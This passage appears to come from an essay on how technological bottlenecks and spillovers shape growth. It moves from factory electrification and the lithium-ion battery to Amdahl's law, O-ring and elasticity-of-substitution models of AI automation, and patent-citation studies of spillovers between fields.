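Factory electrification is the standard example. In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, one engine turned long iron shafts near the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts whether or not this suited the work, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

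The first factory motors probably date from 1883. Manufacturers at first put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). In the 1890s some divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Around the turn of the century a few began to put a separate motor on every machine. Most engineers had advised against this because each motor had to be big enough for its machine's heaviest load, so the total motor capacity was often five to seven times what a shared motor needed.

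Energy savings alone gave manufacturers little reason to switch quickly. Group drive typically used 20 to 25% less coal, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. The large gains came from rearranging the factory. Once the shafts were gone, manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor, summarized reports that factories often produced 20 or 30% more with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

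The gains took another twenty years to show up in the figures for manufacturing as a whole. The table shows the share of factory power that came from electric motors alongside productivity figures that Devine took from the economist John Kendrick, rescaled here so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
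|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour rose by 14% in the first decade, 12% in the second and 72% in the third. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report the same jump in manufacturing's total factor productivity, which grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. They attribute the delay mainly to old factories, which still worked too well for owners to scrap. Electricity from regional power companies also did not become much cheaper until after 1914 to 1917. When firms invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s, they could design them for electric power from the start.

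Paul David made this history famous in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had not raised productivity. Edison had demonstrated his lamp in 1879, but about twenty years later only 3% of American homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, David suggested that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos (electric generators) "everywhere but in the economic statistics". In a model by the economists Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, output can even fall at first, while people invest in what a new technology needs before it becomes useful.

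Electricity probably doesn't explain the whole surge. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of the 1990 article, David linked about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motor capacity. David and Wright give a large role to the end of mass immigration from Europe. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. But productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which points to a common cause.

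This episode offers evidence for both sides. Electricity eventually helped almost all of manufacturing, in a decade when farm productivity grew by only 14%. But this took about forty years, and income per person in the United States stayed close to its long-run trend of 2% growth. Electricity may have been one of the things that kept growth at 2%, as Jones suggested, but it did not make the growth rate keep rising.

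We also shouldn't expect every important invention to produce a surge like this. Economists have classed so many technologies as general-purpose, from the waterwheel to the laser, that David and Wright doubt history is long enough for each to have had its own revolution.

### Reverse salients

Most factories could adopt electric motors only after engineers had fixed a problem in the power system. The historian Thomas Hughes called such a problem a *reverse salient*, a military term for a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest.

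Edison's first power station in New York, which opened in 1882, supplied direct current at about 110 volts to customers within roughly a mile. Copper wires for longer distances cost too much. The power lost in a wire is P²R/V², where P is the power sent, R is the wire's resistance and V is the voltage. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the loss to a hundredth, but Edison's lamps needed a low voltage, and there was no cheap way to convert direct current from one voltage to another. His engineers adopted a three-wire layout that saved more than half of the copper, but this didn't solve the problem of distance.

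Alternating current solved the problem because transformers can raise its voltage for the journey and lower it again at the other end. William Stanley used transformers to light part of Great Barrington, Massachusetts, in 1886. The lack of a good motor then held alternating current back until Nikola Tesla patented one in 1888. By the mid-1890s a textile mill in South Carolina was running on seventeen large alternating-current motors, and factories were moving to Niagara Falls for its cheap hydroelectric power.

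Hughes thought that inventors make progress by turning a vague lag into a definite problem they can work on. Rosenberg had made a similar point in 1969. A firm always wants to cut costs, but that goal is too general to show where to start. An obvious bottleneck gives the firm a starting point, because gains elsewhere are visibly going to waste. For example, the bottoms of early Bessemer converters, the vessels in which steelmakers turned molten iron into steel, wore out after one to three batches. Expensive equipment then stood idle while a worker waited for the converter to cool and climbed in to repair the lining. The American engineer Alexander Holley concentrated on this delay and solved the problem with a removable bottom.

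Labor, as well as machinery, can be the bottleneck that attracts effort. When boilermakers in Manchester went on strike, their employer, William Fairbairn, built a riveting machine, which he patented in 1837. He said that with it, two men and a boy could set as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had set by hand in a twelve-hour day.

Fixing one bottleneck usually exposes another. In the English cotton industry, John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, and in time spinners could not supply enough yarn. From the 1760s, new spinning machines produced so much yarn that weaving became the slow part, which prompted Edmund Cartwright to design a power loom in the 1780s. So a bottleneck can speed up research in the lagging part while it slows the whole industry. Economists who model an economy's slow parts as growing at a fixed rate leave out this response.

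### The lithium-ion battery

Efforts to fix a bottleneck can also fail for a very long time. More than a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900 were electric. They were quiet and easy to start, but their lead-acid batteries were heavy, stored little energy and took hours to charge. The battery was as obvious a bottleneck as any in Rosenberg's examples, and Thomas Edison spent most of a decade developing a nickel-iron one for cars. He had to withdraw the first version because it leaked, and by the time he had a good one, around 1910, petrol cars were displacing electric ones.

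Lead-acid was still the standard rechargeable battery for cars in the 1970s. Nickel-based batteries were better, and the first commercially successful hybrid car, the Toyota Prius, used one in 1997. But Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the Prius still relied mainly on its petrol engine.

Lithium, a very light metal that gives up electrons easily, was the better answer. In the 1970s Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company Exxon, built a rechargeable battery in which lithium ions moved between a lithium-metal electrode and one made of titanium disulfide. It stored a lot of energy for its weight. But with repeated charging, thin whiskers of lithium could grow across the battery and cause a short circuit and sometimes a fire. Exxon gave up on it in the early 1980s.

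Two further inventions made the idea practical. In 1980 John Goodenough's group at Oxford replaced the titanium disulfide with cobalt oxide, which roughly doubled the voltage to four volts. Goodenough knew about metal oxides partly because he had worked on magnetic memory for computers in the 1950s, so this was an unplanned spillover from computing to batteries. Then in 1985 Akira Yoshino, at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, made the battery much safer by replacing the lithium metal with a carbon material that holds lithium ions between its layers.

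Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, for video cameras. The batteries were far too expensive for cars, but people would pay a high price for a small battery that made a camera, phone or laptop lighter. As production grew, manufacturers learned to make the cells more cheaply, and the price per unit of energy stored fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018. The first Tesla, which went on sale in 2008, ran on nearly 7,000 small cells of the kind used in laptops. By 2024, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids.

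It took about twenty years to get from Whittingham's work to the first product, and about fifty for electric cars to reach a fifth of the car market, or more than a century counting from the electric cars of 1900. Progress in electronics had made the battery a bottleneck, but it also created customers who paid for better ones. Car makers got their battery largely because those customers wanted smaller cameras and phones. Power companies now use the same kind of battery to store solar energy for the evening, which has made solar panels more useful.

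### Why some bottlenecks last

The waits in these cases range from a few years to more than a century. The dates in the table are approximate because deciding when a problem became obvious or a solution became practical often requires judgement.

| What was missing | Obvious by | Practical by | Where the solution came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast drill for bicycle hubs | early 1890s | within a few years | gun-making |
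| An accurate cylinder for Watt's engine | 1765 | 1775 | cannon-making |
| Machine tools strong enough for high-speed steel | 1900 | about 1910 | toolmakers' redesigns |
| A way to send electric power over long distances | 1882 | mid-1890s | a rival system, alternating current |
| Factories designed for electric motors | about 1901 | 1920s | new buildings and cheaper power |
| A battery good enough for a mass-market car | 1900 | about 2010 | chemistry, then consumer electronics |

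The quickest fix was one that another trade already had. The bicycle makers only needed to find the oil-tube drill, while Watt had to wait for Wilkinson to adapt a method to a new job.

Bottlenecks are also removed faster when the people who face them know how to fix them. Rosenberg suggests that this is why industry dealt with its bottlenecks faster than farming did. An engineer could design a stronger machine after seeing one shake itself apart, but a farmer whose crop failed could not breed a better plant or analyse the soil. Many such farming problems could not be solved until there were agricultural colleges and new professions such as genetics.

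The main obstacle to using individual electric motors in factories was that owners would have had to abandon buildings and machinery that still worked. Engineers already knew by 1901 what the motors could do. The length of such a delay depends on how long the old equipment lasts and how cheap the replacement gets, and cleverer inventors would not have shortened it much.

The battery was the hardest case because a car battery must be light, powerful, safe, cheap and able to survive many hundreds of charges, all at once. Improving one quality often makes another worse, as Exxon found when its high-energy battery caught fire. Testing whether a battery will last for years is also slow. It finally helped that customers were willing to pay for batteries that were not yet good enough for cars. A bottleneck with no such intermediate market may last longer, since nobody earns anything until the whole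 problem is solved.

All of these cases ended in success, which makes them a poor guide to how quickly people remove bottlenecks in general. Rosenberg warned that historical examples prove nothing on their own. A historian writing in 1925 would have listed the car battery among the failures, and some problems that look hopeless today may also be solved eventually. Other problems were never solved. As guns improved in the sixteenth century, armourers made heavier and more ingenious armour, until one suit made for the Duke of Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces. Armour that could stop a bullet was too heavy to fight in, and by the mid-seventeenth century most infantry wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin.

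## The arithmetic of the slowest link

A lagging part can cancel anywhere from very little to nearly all of the benefit of an advance elsewhere. The amount depends on how much of the work the lagging part accounts for, how well people can do without it, and whether they can move effort to it from the parts that have become faster.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest rule comes from computer design. In the 1960s some engineers wanted to build faster computers by connecting many processors, and Gene Amdahl of IBM argued against it. Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data. This work seemed to have to be done in sequence, so more processors would not speed it up. He thought designers of specialised machines might halve the housekeeping but were very unlikely to cut it to a third, so he put the limit at five to seven times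 the speed of one processor.

The paper contains no equations, but engineers now state Amdahl's law as a formula. If a fraction p of a job becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and a machine can speed up nine of them. If the machine is 10 times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours, which is 5.3 times faster. If it is 100 times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours, or 9.2 times faster. Even an instantaneous machine leaves one hour of work, so the job can never get more than ten times faster.

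This assumes that people still want the same job done. In a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observed that the sequential part becomes negligible when people use the extra processors on bigger problems. In the same ten hours, a computer with 100 processors could do one hour of housekeeping and 900 processor-hours of everything else, about 90 times as much work as a single processor. The extra work is useful to a weather forecaster who wants a more detailed map, but not to someone who only wants the original job done sooner.

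### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer applied similar reasoning to mistakes. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product needs n tasks, and expected output is

k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the amount of capital, α measures how much capital adds, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Each q is the average share of the product's value that survives one task. A worker with a q of 0.99 might do the task perfectly 99% of the time and ruin the product the other 1%.

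If a product needs ten tasks and workers get each one right 99% of the time, about 90% of the products come out right. At 95% per task, only 60% do. If nine tasks are always done perfectly and the tenth goes wrong half the time, half of the products fail, and the other nine tasks can't be improved to make up for it. Hiring more people doesn't help either, because in this model two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one.

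The model also gives a reason for progress to spread, because improving one task makes it more worthwhile to improve the others. Suppose a firm raises its success rate on the tenth task from 50% to 100%. This saves about 46 products in every hundred if the other nine tasks each go right 99% of the time, but only about one in a thousand if they each go right half the time.

*The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, by the economist Garett Jones, adds a second kind of job, in which two mediocre workers get as much done as one excellent worker. An economy contains both kinds, so we need a formula that allows for different degrees of substitution.

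### A formula for any degree of substitution

Economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, written here as s:

Y = (a₁Y₁^((s−1)/s) + a₂Y₂^((s−1)/s) + …)^(s/(s−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that people or machines complete, and the a's weight each task by its importance. When s is 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and the formula works like the average speed of a round trip. A driver who goes out at 30 miles an hour and comes back infinitely fast still averages only 60 miles an hour for the whole trip.

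The table gives total output for a firm with two equally important tasks, designing and building. Output starts at 1, and only designing gets more productive.

| Elasticity s | Designing doubles | Designing rises tenfold | Designing becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | no limit |

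The elasticity makes little difference at first. When designing doubles, output rises by 25% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2. The difference becomes very large only when one task gets far ahead of the other, so we may not learn much about what very capable AI would do from data on a period of modest changes.

With a low elasticity, most of the benefit also comes from the first increases in productivity. At an elasticity of 0.3, doubling the productivity of designing yields about 70% of the gain that infinite productivity would.

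### What infinite productivity would be worth

When s is below 1, the exponent (s − 1)/s is negative. As the amount of a task goes to infinity, its term in the formula therefore goes to zero. If markets are competitive, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of total costs. So if tasks with a cost share of c become infinitely productive, the sum falls to 1 − c of its old value. Raising this to the power s/(s − 1) gives

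new output / old output = (1/(1 − c))^(s/(1−s))

Jones's figure of a 2% gain from unlimited free software matches this formula when c is 2% and s is 0.5. When s is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is just under 1%.

They then suppose that machines do all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. They put this at half of all labour income, or one third of GDP. Output rises by 18% if s is 0.3, rises by 50% if s is 0.5, and more than triples if s is 0.75. (The formula actually gives 19% for the first of these, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes that figure from Jones's later journal article.)

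Jones and Tonetti derive the formula behind these figures "assuming no other changes", so the amount of every remaining task stays the same. When machines take over the work of programmers and accountants, those people are assumed to produce nothing. In reality many of them would find other work.

Suppose instead that all the freed inputs move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there. Those tasks used to get a share 1 − c of all inputs and now get all of them, so the amount of each rises by a factor of 1/(1 − c). The gain becomes

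(1/(1 − c))^(s/(1−s)) × 1/(1 − c) = (1/(1 − c))^(1/(1−s))

This gain follows from Jones and Tonetti's production function, though they don't calculate it. A similar exponent appears in their formula for how output per worker rises as people concentrate on fewer tasks. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Elasticity s | Software (2%), inputs stay idle | Software, inputs move | Cognitive work (one third), inputs stay idle | Cognitive work, inputs move |
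|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |

In the top row, moving the inputs gives the same answer as Amdahl's law. If a third of a job becomes instantaneous, the whole job gets 1.5 times faster, because whoever was doing that third can go straight on to the rest.

A gain of 78% is probably too high, because it requires office workers to substitute for machines and buildings as well as for other workers. If they only join the people who do physical and personal work, the labour available for that work doubles while the amount of machinery stays the same. The same production function then gives a gain of about 48% at an elasticity of 0.3. Even that requires former accountants to be as productive as nurses or electricians. A gain near 19% is therefore plausible soon after the change,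 and a much larger one once people have had time to retrain.

*Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) finds that productivity is especially sensitive to tasks with few workers, because these become bottlenecks. A few people moving into such tasks could therefore do a lot of good.

Similar shifts happen within a single job. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation*, when a machine takes over one of a worker's tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. The value of automating a task therefore depends on the other tasks in the job, and a firm may have to automate several at once to benefit.

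The gains from automation may also be delayed. Workers sometimes keep doing a task that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at related tasks. *Workflows and Automation* shows that in this case automating the first few tasks in a group may add little or nothing to output, while automating the rest adds more.

The last tasks also matter most in the production formula. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.3 and freed inputs stay idle, making two thirds of the economy infinitely productive raises output by 60%, and making 95% infinitely productive raises it 3.6-fold. If all the freed inputs could move into the remaining 5%, output would rise about 72-fold. The remaining 5% limits output in both cases, but the limit is about 20 times higher when the inputs can move.

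### Bottlenecks inside one technology

A technology can also have bottlenecks among its own parts. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a product or process as a set of connected parts, each with a cost. A part can be a physical component or a step such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Changing one part also changes the costs of others.

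Progress in the model comes from trial and error. At each try, the inventor picks a part at random and draws new costs for it and for every part that depends on it. The inventor keeps the new costs only if they add up to less than the old ones.

Suppose a product has a single part, and each try at improving it yields a random cost between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the current cost is 0.1, one try in ten will beat it, and a successful try will on average halve it. At 0.05, only one try in twenty will succeed. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many tries as the one before, even though the inventors are no less skilled.

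Connections make this harder because several parts have to come out cheap at the same time. If each change affects three parts, halving the cost cuts the chance of another success to about an eighth. In general, after t tries the total cost C follows

C ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here d is the number of parts that each change affects, counting the part being changed, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. If γd is 1, doubling the number of tries halves the cost. If γd is 3, it cuts the cost by only about 20%, a typical fall in an industry's costs each time its total production doubles. The number of parts doesn't affect the long-run pace, so a product with many parts and few connections will eventually improve faster than one with few parts that all affect one another.

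If we measure the level of a technology by S = 1/C, the model gives the growth equation from the first section, dS/dt = S^(1−b), up to a constant, with b = γd. Since b is above 0, a steady pace requires more tries every year, so connections between parts are one possible reason chipmakers needed more and more research.

In most real designs, some parts have more connections than others. For each part, we can find the smallest group of parts that includes it and that inventors can change together. The part whose smallest group is largest sets the long-run pace of improvement for the whole design.

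Suppose a product has two parts that cost the same at first. Inventors can change one of them in a group of two and the other only in a group of four, and γ is 1. When the easier part's cost has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value, the harder part's is still about a tenth. The harder part now makes up 91% of the total cost, so further progress on the easier part can barely lower the total. This bottleneck appeared because one part improved faster than the other.

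A single part like this also makes progress uneven. Inventors rarely improve it, but when they do, the total cost drops sharply. If several parts are equally slow, their improvements come at different times and the total cost falls more smoothly. In the model, a large advance can therefore come soon after a long period without progress.

The model's biggest simplification is to assume that inventors search blindly. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who knows some science should do better than chance. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this model and similar ones for leaving out the exchange between science and technology, through which many spillovers reach a product. The link between connections and pace is also hard to test, because nobody has a good way to measure γ separately.

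### Redesigning around the weak part

McNerney and colleagues also treat the design as fixed, but engineers can change which parts affect one another. A standard plug, for example, lets a manufacturer redesign a lamp without changing the wiring in the wall. If γ is 1 and a redesign shrinks the critical group from four parts to two, doubling the number of tries cuts the cost by 29% instead of 16%.

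Computer designers eventually found a way around Amdahl's limit too. When single processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, chipmakers put several on each chip, and programmers rewrote software to use them. Graphics processors took this much further, and they suit neural networks well because most of the calculations in training one can run at the same time. Amdahl's law still holds, but people found valuable jobs in which the sequential part is tiny. Amdahl had conceded that computer designers had overcome each previous bottleneck, even though it was hard to foresee how.

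People can also remove a task. Digital cameras eliminated film developing, which in the production formula has the same effect as making that task infinitely productive. Jones and Tonetti keep the set of tasks fixed and treat a redesign as a new procedure for an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and then a tractor. This approach is simpler, but it may understate what people can achieve by reorganising the work.

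Offices can do this as well. Peyman Shahidi, a doctoral student at MIT Sloan who studies AI and work, advises firms to group the tasks that AI can do and to reduce how often work passes between people and machines. A firm that just adds AI to its existing routine may see only small gains.

### Research that follows prices

The other reply is that bottlenecks attract research because fixing them is profitable. The economist Daron Acemoglu developed this idea in his work on *directed technical change*, in which inventors choose which input to make more productive. Scarce inputs are expensive, which makes it profitable to get more out of them, but plentiful inputs offer a larger market for new inventions. Acemoglu showed that the price effect outweighs the market-size effect when the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1. This is also when weak links matter, so research should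 move towards them.

The incentive to improve the slowest link can be very strong. In the firm that designs and builds, with an elasticity of 0.5, building accounts for 91% of all costs once designing is ten times more productive. A 1% improvement in building is then worth ten times as much as a 1% improvement in designing. Jones likewise says that weak links are scarce and therefore "earn high returns".

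AI research fits this theory fairly well, even though it might look like more money for computing, which is already the fast part. Workers receive about two thirds of US income, so a machine that can do their work has a far larger market than one that only makes existing software run faster.

A strong incentive does not guarantee a solution, as Edison's work on car batteries showed. If a 1% improvement in building is worth ten times as much as a 1% improvement in designing but takes ten times as much research, the two kinds of research are equally attractive. Inventors then have no reason to shift more effort to building, and the gap remains. Research also does little about bottlenecks that come from law or custom, such as a required waiting period. Directed research is a good reason to expect some weak links to improve faster than they did in the past, but economists' models can't estimate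 how much faster without evidence on each one.

### How low is the elasticity?

Nobody observes the elasticity between tasks directly, so economists start with the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a mean of 0.3 from a 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, and estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval (2021) and about 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025). When wages rise, firms shift some tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks and use the lowest, 0.3.

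They also point to computers. When an input with an elasticity below 1 gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but total spending on it still falls. The share of US business income going to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s. It then fell to about 3.0%, even though computers had spread almost everywhere.

This is good evidence that the elasticity is below 1, but not that it is as low as 0.3 over decades. Suppose computing became ten times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000, which is probably an underestimate for processors. With an elasticity of 0.3, its income share should have fallen from 4.3% to below 1%. The actual fall to 3.0% implies an elasticity of about 0.85, or higher if the price fell further. The calculation is rough because information technology includes equipment that got cheaper more slowly than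 processors, and the figures predate most of the spending on AI data centres.

Both numbers may be right. An elasticity of 0.3 could describe a fixed set of uses for computers, and the higher figure could include the new uses people found as computers got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti accept that the elasticity between capital and labour is higher when firms can change which tasks they automate, and their growth simulations allow for this. Their calculations with infinite productivity don't, so they describe a shorter period.

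Market size can also matter. Before a firm can use AI for a task, someone often has to pay to train or adapt a system, and this cost is the same whether the firm does the task a hundred times or a million. In the model in *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI's advantage over workers therefore depends on the scale of the task, and the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is a result of the model instead of a fixed number. If training gets cheaper or more firms share its cost, AI could replace workers in tasks where it was previously too expensive.

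Consumers can substitute more easily than producers. A car maker can't replace missing brakes with extra seats, but a family can spend less on restaurant meals and more on films if films get cheap enough. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines a low elasticity of substitution between inputs with a high one between final products. Weak links still limit how much of each product firms can make, but total income depends disproportionately on the most productive industries.

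The forecast depends heavily on the choice of elasticity. If we put 0.85 into the formula for cognitive work, output rises about tenfold even when the freed workers stay idle, compared with 19% at 0.3. The 0.85 figure comes from decades in which people gradually found new uses for cheap computers, so it would be wrong to expect a tenfold gain soon after machines learned to do the work, or to treat 19% as the limit on what they could add over several decades.

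## What patent records show about spillovers

The historical cases prove that spillovers happen, but historians tend to write about the ones that mattered. Patents are a much larger and less selective sample, covering millions of minor inventions along with the famous ones. Most patents cite the earlier ones they build on, and economists use these citations to estimate how much progress in one field adds to progress in another, a quantity that Kurzweil and his critics disagree about.

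### Turning citations into a map

Patent offices sort patents into technology classes, such as optics or organic chemistry. To build an *innovation network*, researchers calculate the share of each class's citations that goes to each class, including itself. If drone patents make 1,000 citations, with 500 to earlier drone patents, 300 to battery patents and 200 to camera patents, then drones have a link of 0.5 to themselves, 0.3 to batteries and 0.2 to cameras. Economists call batteries *upstream* of drones, and drones *downstream* of batteries, because knowledge flows from batteries to drones.

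Links between technologies often run mostly one way. Drone makers may depend heavily on battery research while battery researchers learn almost nothing from drones. A feedback loop needs strong links in both directions, or a chain of links that leads back to the first technology.

Patents are cited mostly by later patents in their own field. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, sorted US patents into 484 classes within six broad categories. A year after an invention, 62% of the citations it gets come from its own class and 81% from its own category. After ten years these shares are 51% and 75%, so knowledge spreads further with time, but slowly. The citation links between fields also change slowly, with a correlation above 0.9 from one decade to the next, so older links can help to predict later inventions.

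### Predicting patents from upstream fields

Acemoglu and colleagues did this with 1.8 million patents. They measured the links from citations made in 1975–1994, and then tested whether earlier patenting in upstream fields predicted how much each field patented after 1995. For field j in year t, the prediction is

expected patents = sum over upstream fields k and delays a of (citation rate from j to k after a years) × (patents in k in year t − a)

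The delays range from one to ten years. If drone inventors typically cite battery patents that are seven years old, the battery patents of 1990 count most towards the drone prediction for 1997.

In one example, coatings had about as many patents as nuclear and X-ray technology in 1975–1984. Coatings drew about a quarter of its outside knowledge from miscellaneous chemicals, while nuclear and X-ray technology drew about a quarter from electrical measuring and testing. Over the next decade, miscellaneous chemicals grew much faster than electrical measuring and testing. After 1995, coatings grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-ray technology.

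Across 36 fields, the predictions explain 55% of the variation in patenting levels, even when each field's citations to itself are excluded. This figure makes the method look better than it is, because big fields tend to stay big with or without advances upstream. A better test compares each field with its own average and removes changes shared by all fields. In that test, upstream patenting explains 14% of the variation. A 10% rise in expected patents goes with a rise of about 8.5% in actual patents, or 3 to 4% across 353 narrower classes.

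Two details limit how far this result applies to technology as a whole. Nearly all of the effect comes from the ten classes that a field cites most, and Acemoglu and colleagues find no clear effect from the next ten or from all the rest combined. When they group fields by official category instead, they find no effect from outside a field's own category, though this grouping is cruder. The results also depend on keeping at least some computer and communications fields in the data, so the effect may largely reflect computing in its best decades. Kurzweil's law is supposed to hold for technology in general, though he would expect computing to stand out.

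### Testing growth rates against a shuffled map

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, studied growth rates, which are a harder test because they are far less predictable than levels. They used almost 10 million US patents from 1836 to 2017, in about 650 fields. Their maps start in 1947 because earlier patents have poor citation records, but the maps include later patents' citations to patents from before that year.

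One study of patent records compared each field's growth with the average growth of the other fields it cites, weighted by how often it cites them. Fields whose sources grew quickly from 2000 to 2010 tended to grow quickly themselves. To see how much of this could be chance, the study reassigned each field's citation links at random 1,000 times, which brought the correlation to around zero. With the real links, the correlation is clearly positive and has tended to get stronger over the decades.

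They then fitted a network model to the data up to 2002 and used it to forecast each field's patents for 2003 to 2017. On average, its error was 20 percentage points smaller than that of a standard method that extends each field's own past. The difference rose to 28 points when the model was also given the neighbouring fields' future growth, but nobody making a real forecast would have that information.

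The forecasts without this future knowledge did better on average in only 63% of fields. Some of the gain may also come from averaging. A single field's history is noisy, and pulling its forecast towards those of similar fields could reduce the error even if no knowledge passed between them.

### How mutual help multiplies growth

In the model, new knowledge in field i arrives at the rate

dKᵢ/dt = θᵢ × Rᵢ^α × K₁^(βWᵢ₁) × K₂^(βWᵢ₂) × …

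Kᵢ is the field's stock of knowledge, Rᵢ is its research effort, and θᵢ allows research to be easier in some fields than in others. The W's are the links from the citation map, and they add up to 1 for each field. α measures how much extra research adds. β measures how much existing knowledge helps. If knowledge in every field rises by 1%, new knowledge arrives about β% faster.

If research effort in field i grows at a constant rate λᵢ, and β is below 1, growth eventually settles at

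gᵢ = αλᵢ + β × (Wᵢ₁g₁ + Wᵢ₂g₂ + …)

So a field's growth comes partly from its own growing research effort and partly from the average growth of the fields it draws on, including itself.

Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with two fields, setting both α and β to 0.5. Research effort grows by 2% a year in the first field and 5% in the second.

| | Growth of first field | Growth of second field |
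|---|---|---|
| Each field uses only its own knowledge | 2% | 5% |
| Each field draws equally on both | 2.75% | 4.25% |
| Same, but research in the first field grows by 4% | 4.25% | 4.75% |

Linking the fields leaves their average growth at 3.5%. The slow field speeds up and the fast one slows down, which is a mild case of the harm from uneven progress described in the next section. In the last row, extra research in the first field raises growth in both.

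With the real patent data, the estimate of β is 0.85 for growth over one year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten. Suppose extra research adds one percentage point to growth in every field. If β is 0.85, the new knowledge adds another 0.85 points, which add another 0.72, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.85), or 6.7 points.

Estimates of β are below 1, so each round of spillovers is smaller than the one before, and together they multiply growth by a finite amount. If β were 1 or more, the rounds would never shrink and their total would have no limit. A later section gives the condition for explosive growth when technologies differ.

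When all fields grow together, β equals 1 − b in the growth equation from the first section, so these estimates imply that b is between 0.06 and 0.15. Growth then stays steady only if research effort keeps growing, as in the chip industry. These estimates suggest that spillovers make additional research much more valuable but don't remove the need for it.

β also includes each field's use of its own past knowledge, so it overstates how much fields help one another. The last column of the table shows the multiplier for a field that makes 60% of its citations to itself, if knowledge in all the other fields stood still.

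| Period over which growth is measured | β | Full multiplier | Multiplier from own knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.85 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Five years | 0.93 | 14.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten years | 0.94 | 16.7 | 2.3 |

The full multiplier is very sensitive to small errors in β when β is close to 1. It would also take a very long time to appear. If knowledge grows by 5% a year in the long run, the model implies that a change in the growth of research effort takes roughly 90 years to have half of its effect when β is 0.85, and roughly 230 years when it is 0.94. Pichler and colleagues estimated β as if growth had already settled, which is hard to reconcile with such slow adjustment. I would therefore take the multipliers as a sign that spillovers are large, but I wouldn't use them in a forecast.

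### Which fields feed the most others

*Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (2021) extended the map to 36 million patents from more than 40 patent offices. Liu and Ma call a field central if many other fields cite it, especially central ones. In the latest draft (June 2024), the four most central of 131 fields are medical science, computing, basic electric elements (which include semiconductors) and electric communication. Central fields rarely cite less central ones in return.

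These rankings depend on the method. Acemoglu and colleagues found that drugs were near the edge of their network, while electrical devices and materials handling were near the middle.

Liu and Ma also calculated how a country should divide its research among fields. Research in a field is valuable because it improves that field's own products and later helps other fields. Liu and Ma discount the future by 5% a year and estimate that the effect of past patents halves about every four years. With these figures, each round of spillovers counts 77% as much as the one before.

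By this standard, the United States in the early 2010s did about 45% less semiconductor research than it should have, and too much research on electric communication. Moving researchers from their 2010 fields to the best division, without hiring any more, would be worth as much to Americans as consuming 8.04% more every year. The figure is 5.64% for Japan and 4.09% for Germany. At a 5% discount rate, the American gain about equals that from raising annual growth by 0.4 percentage points forever.

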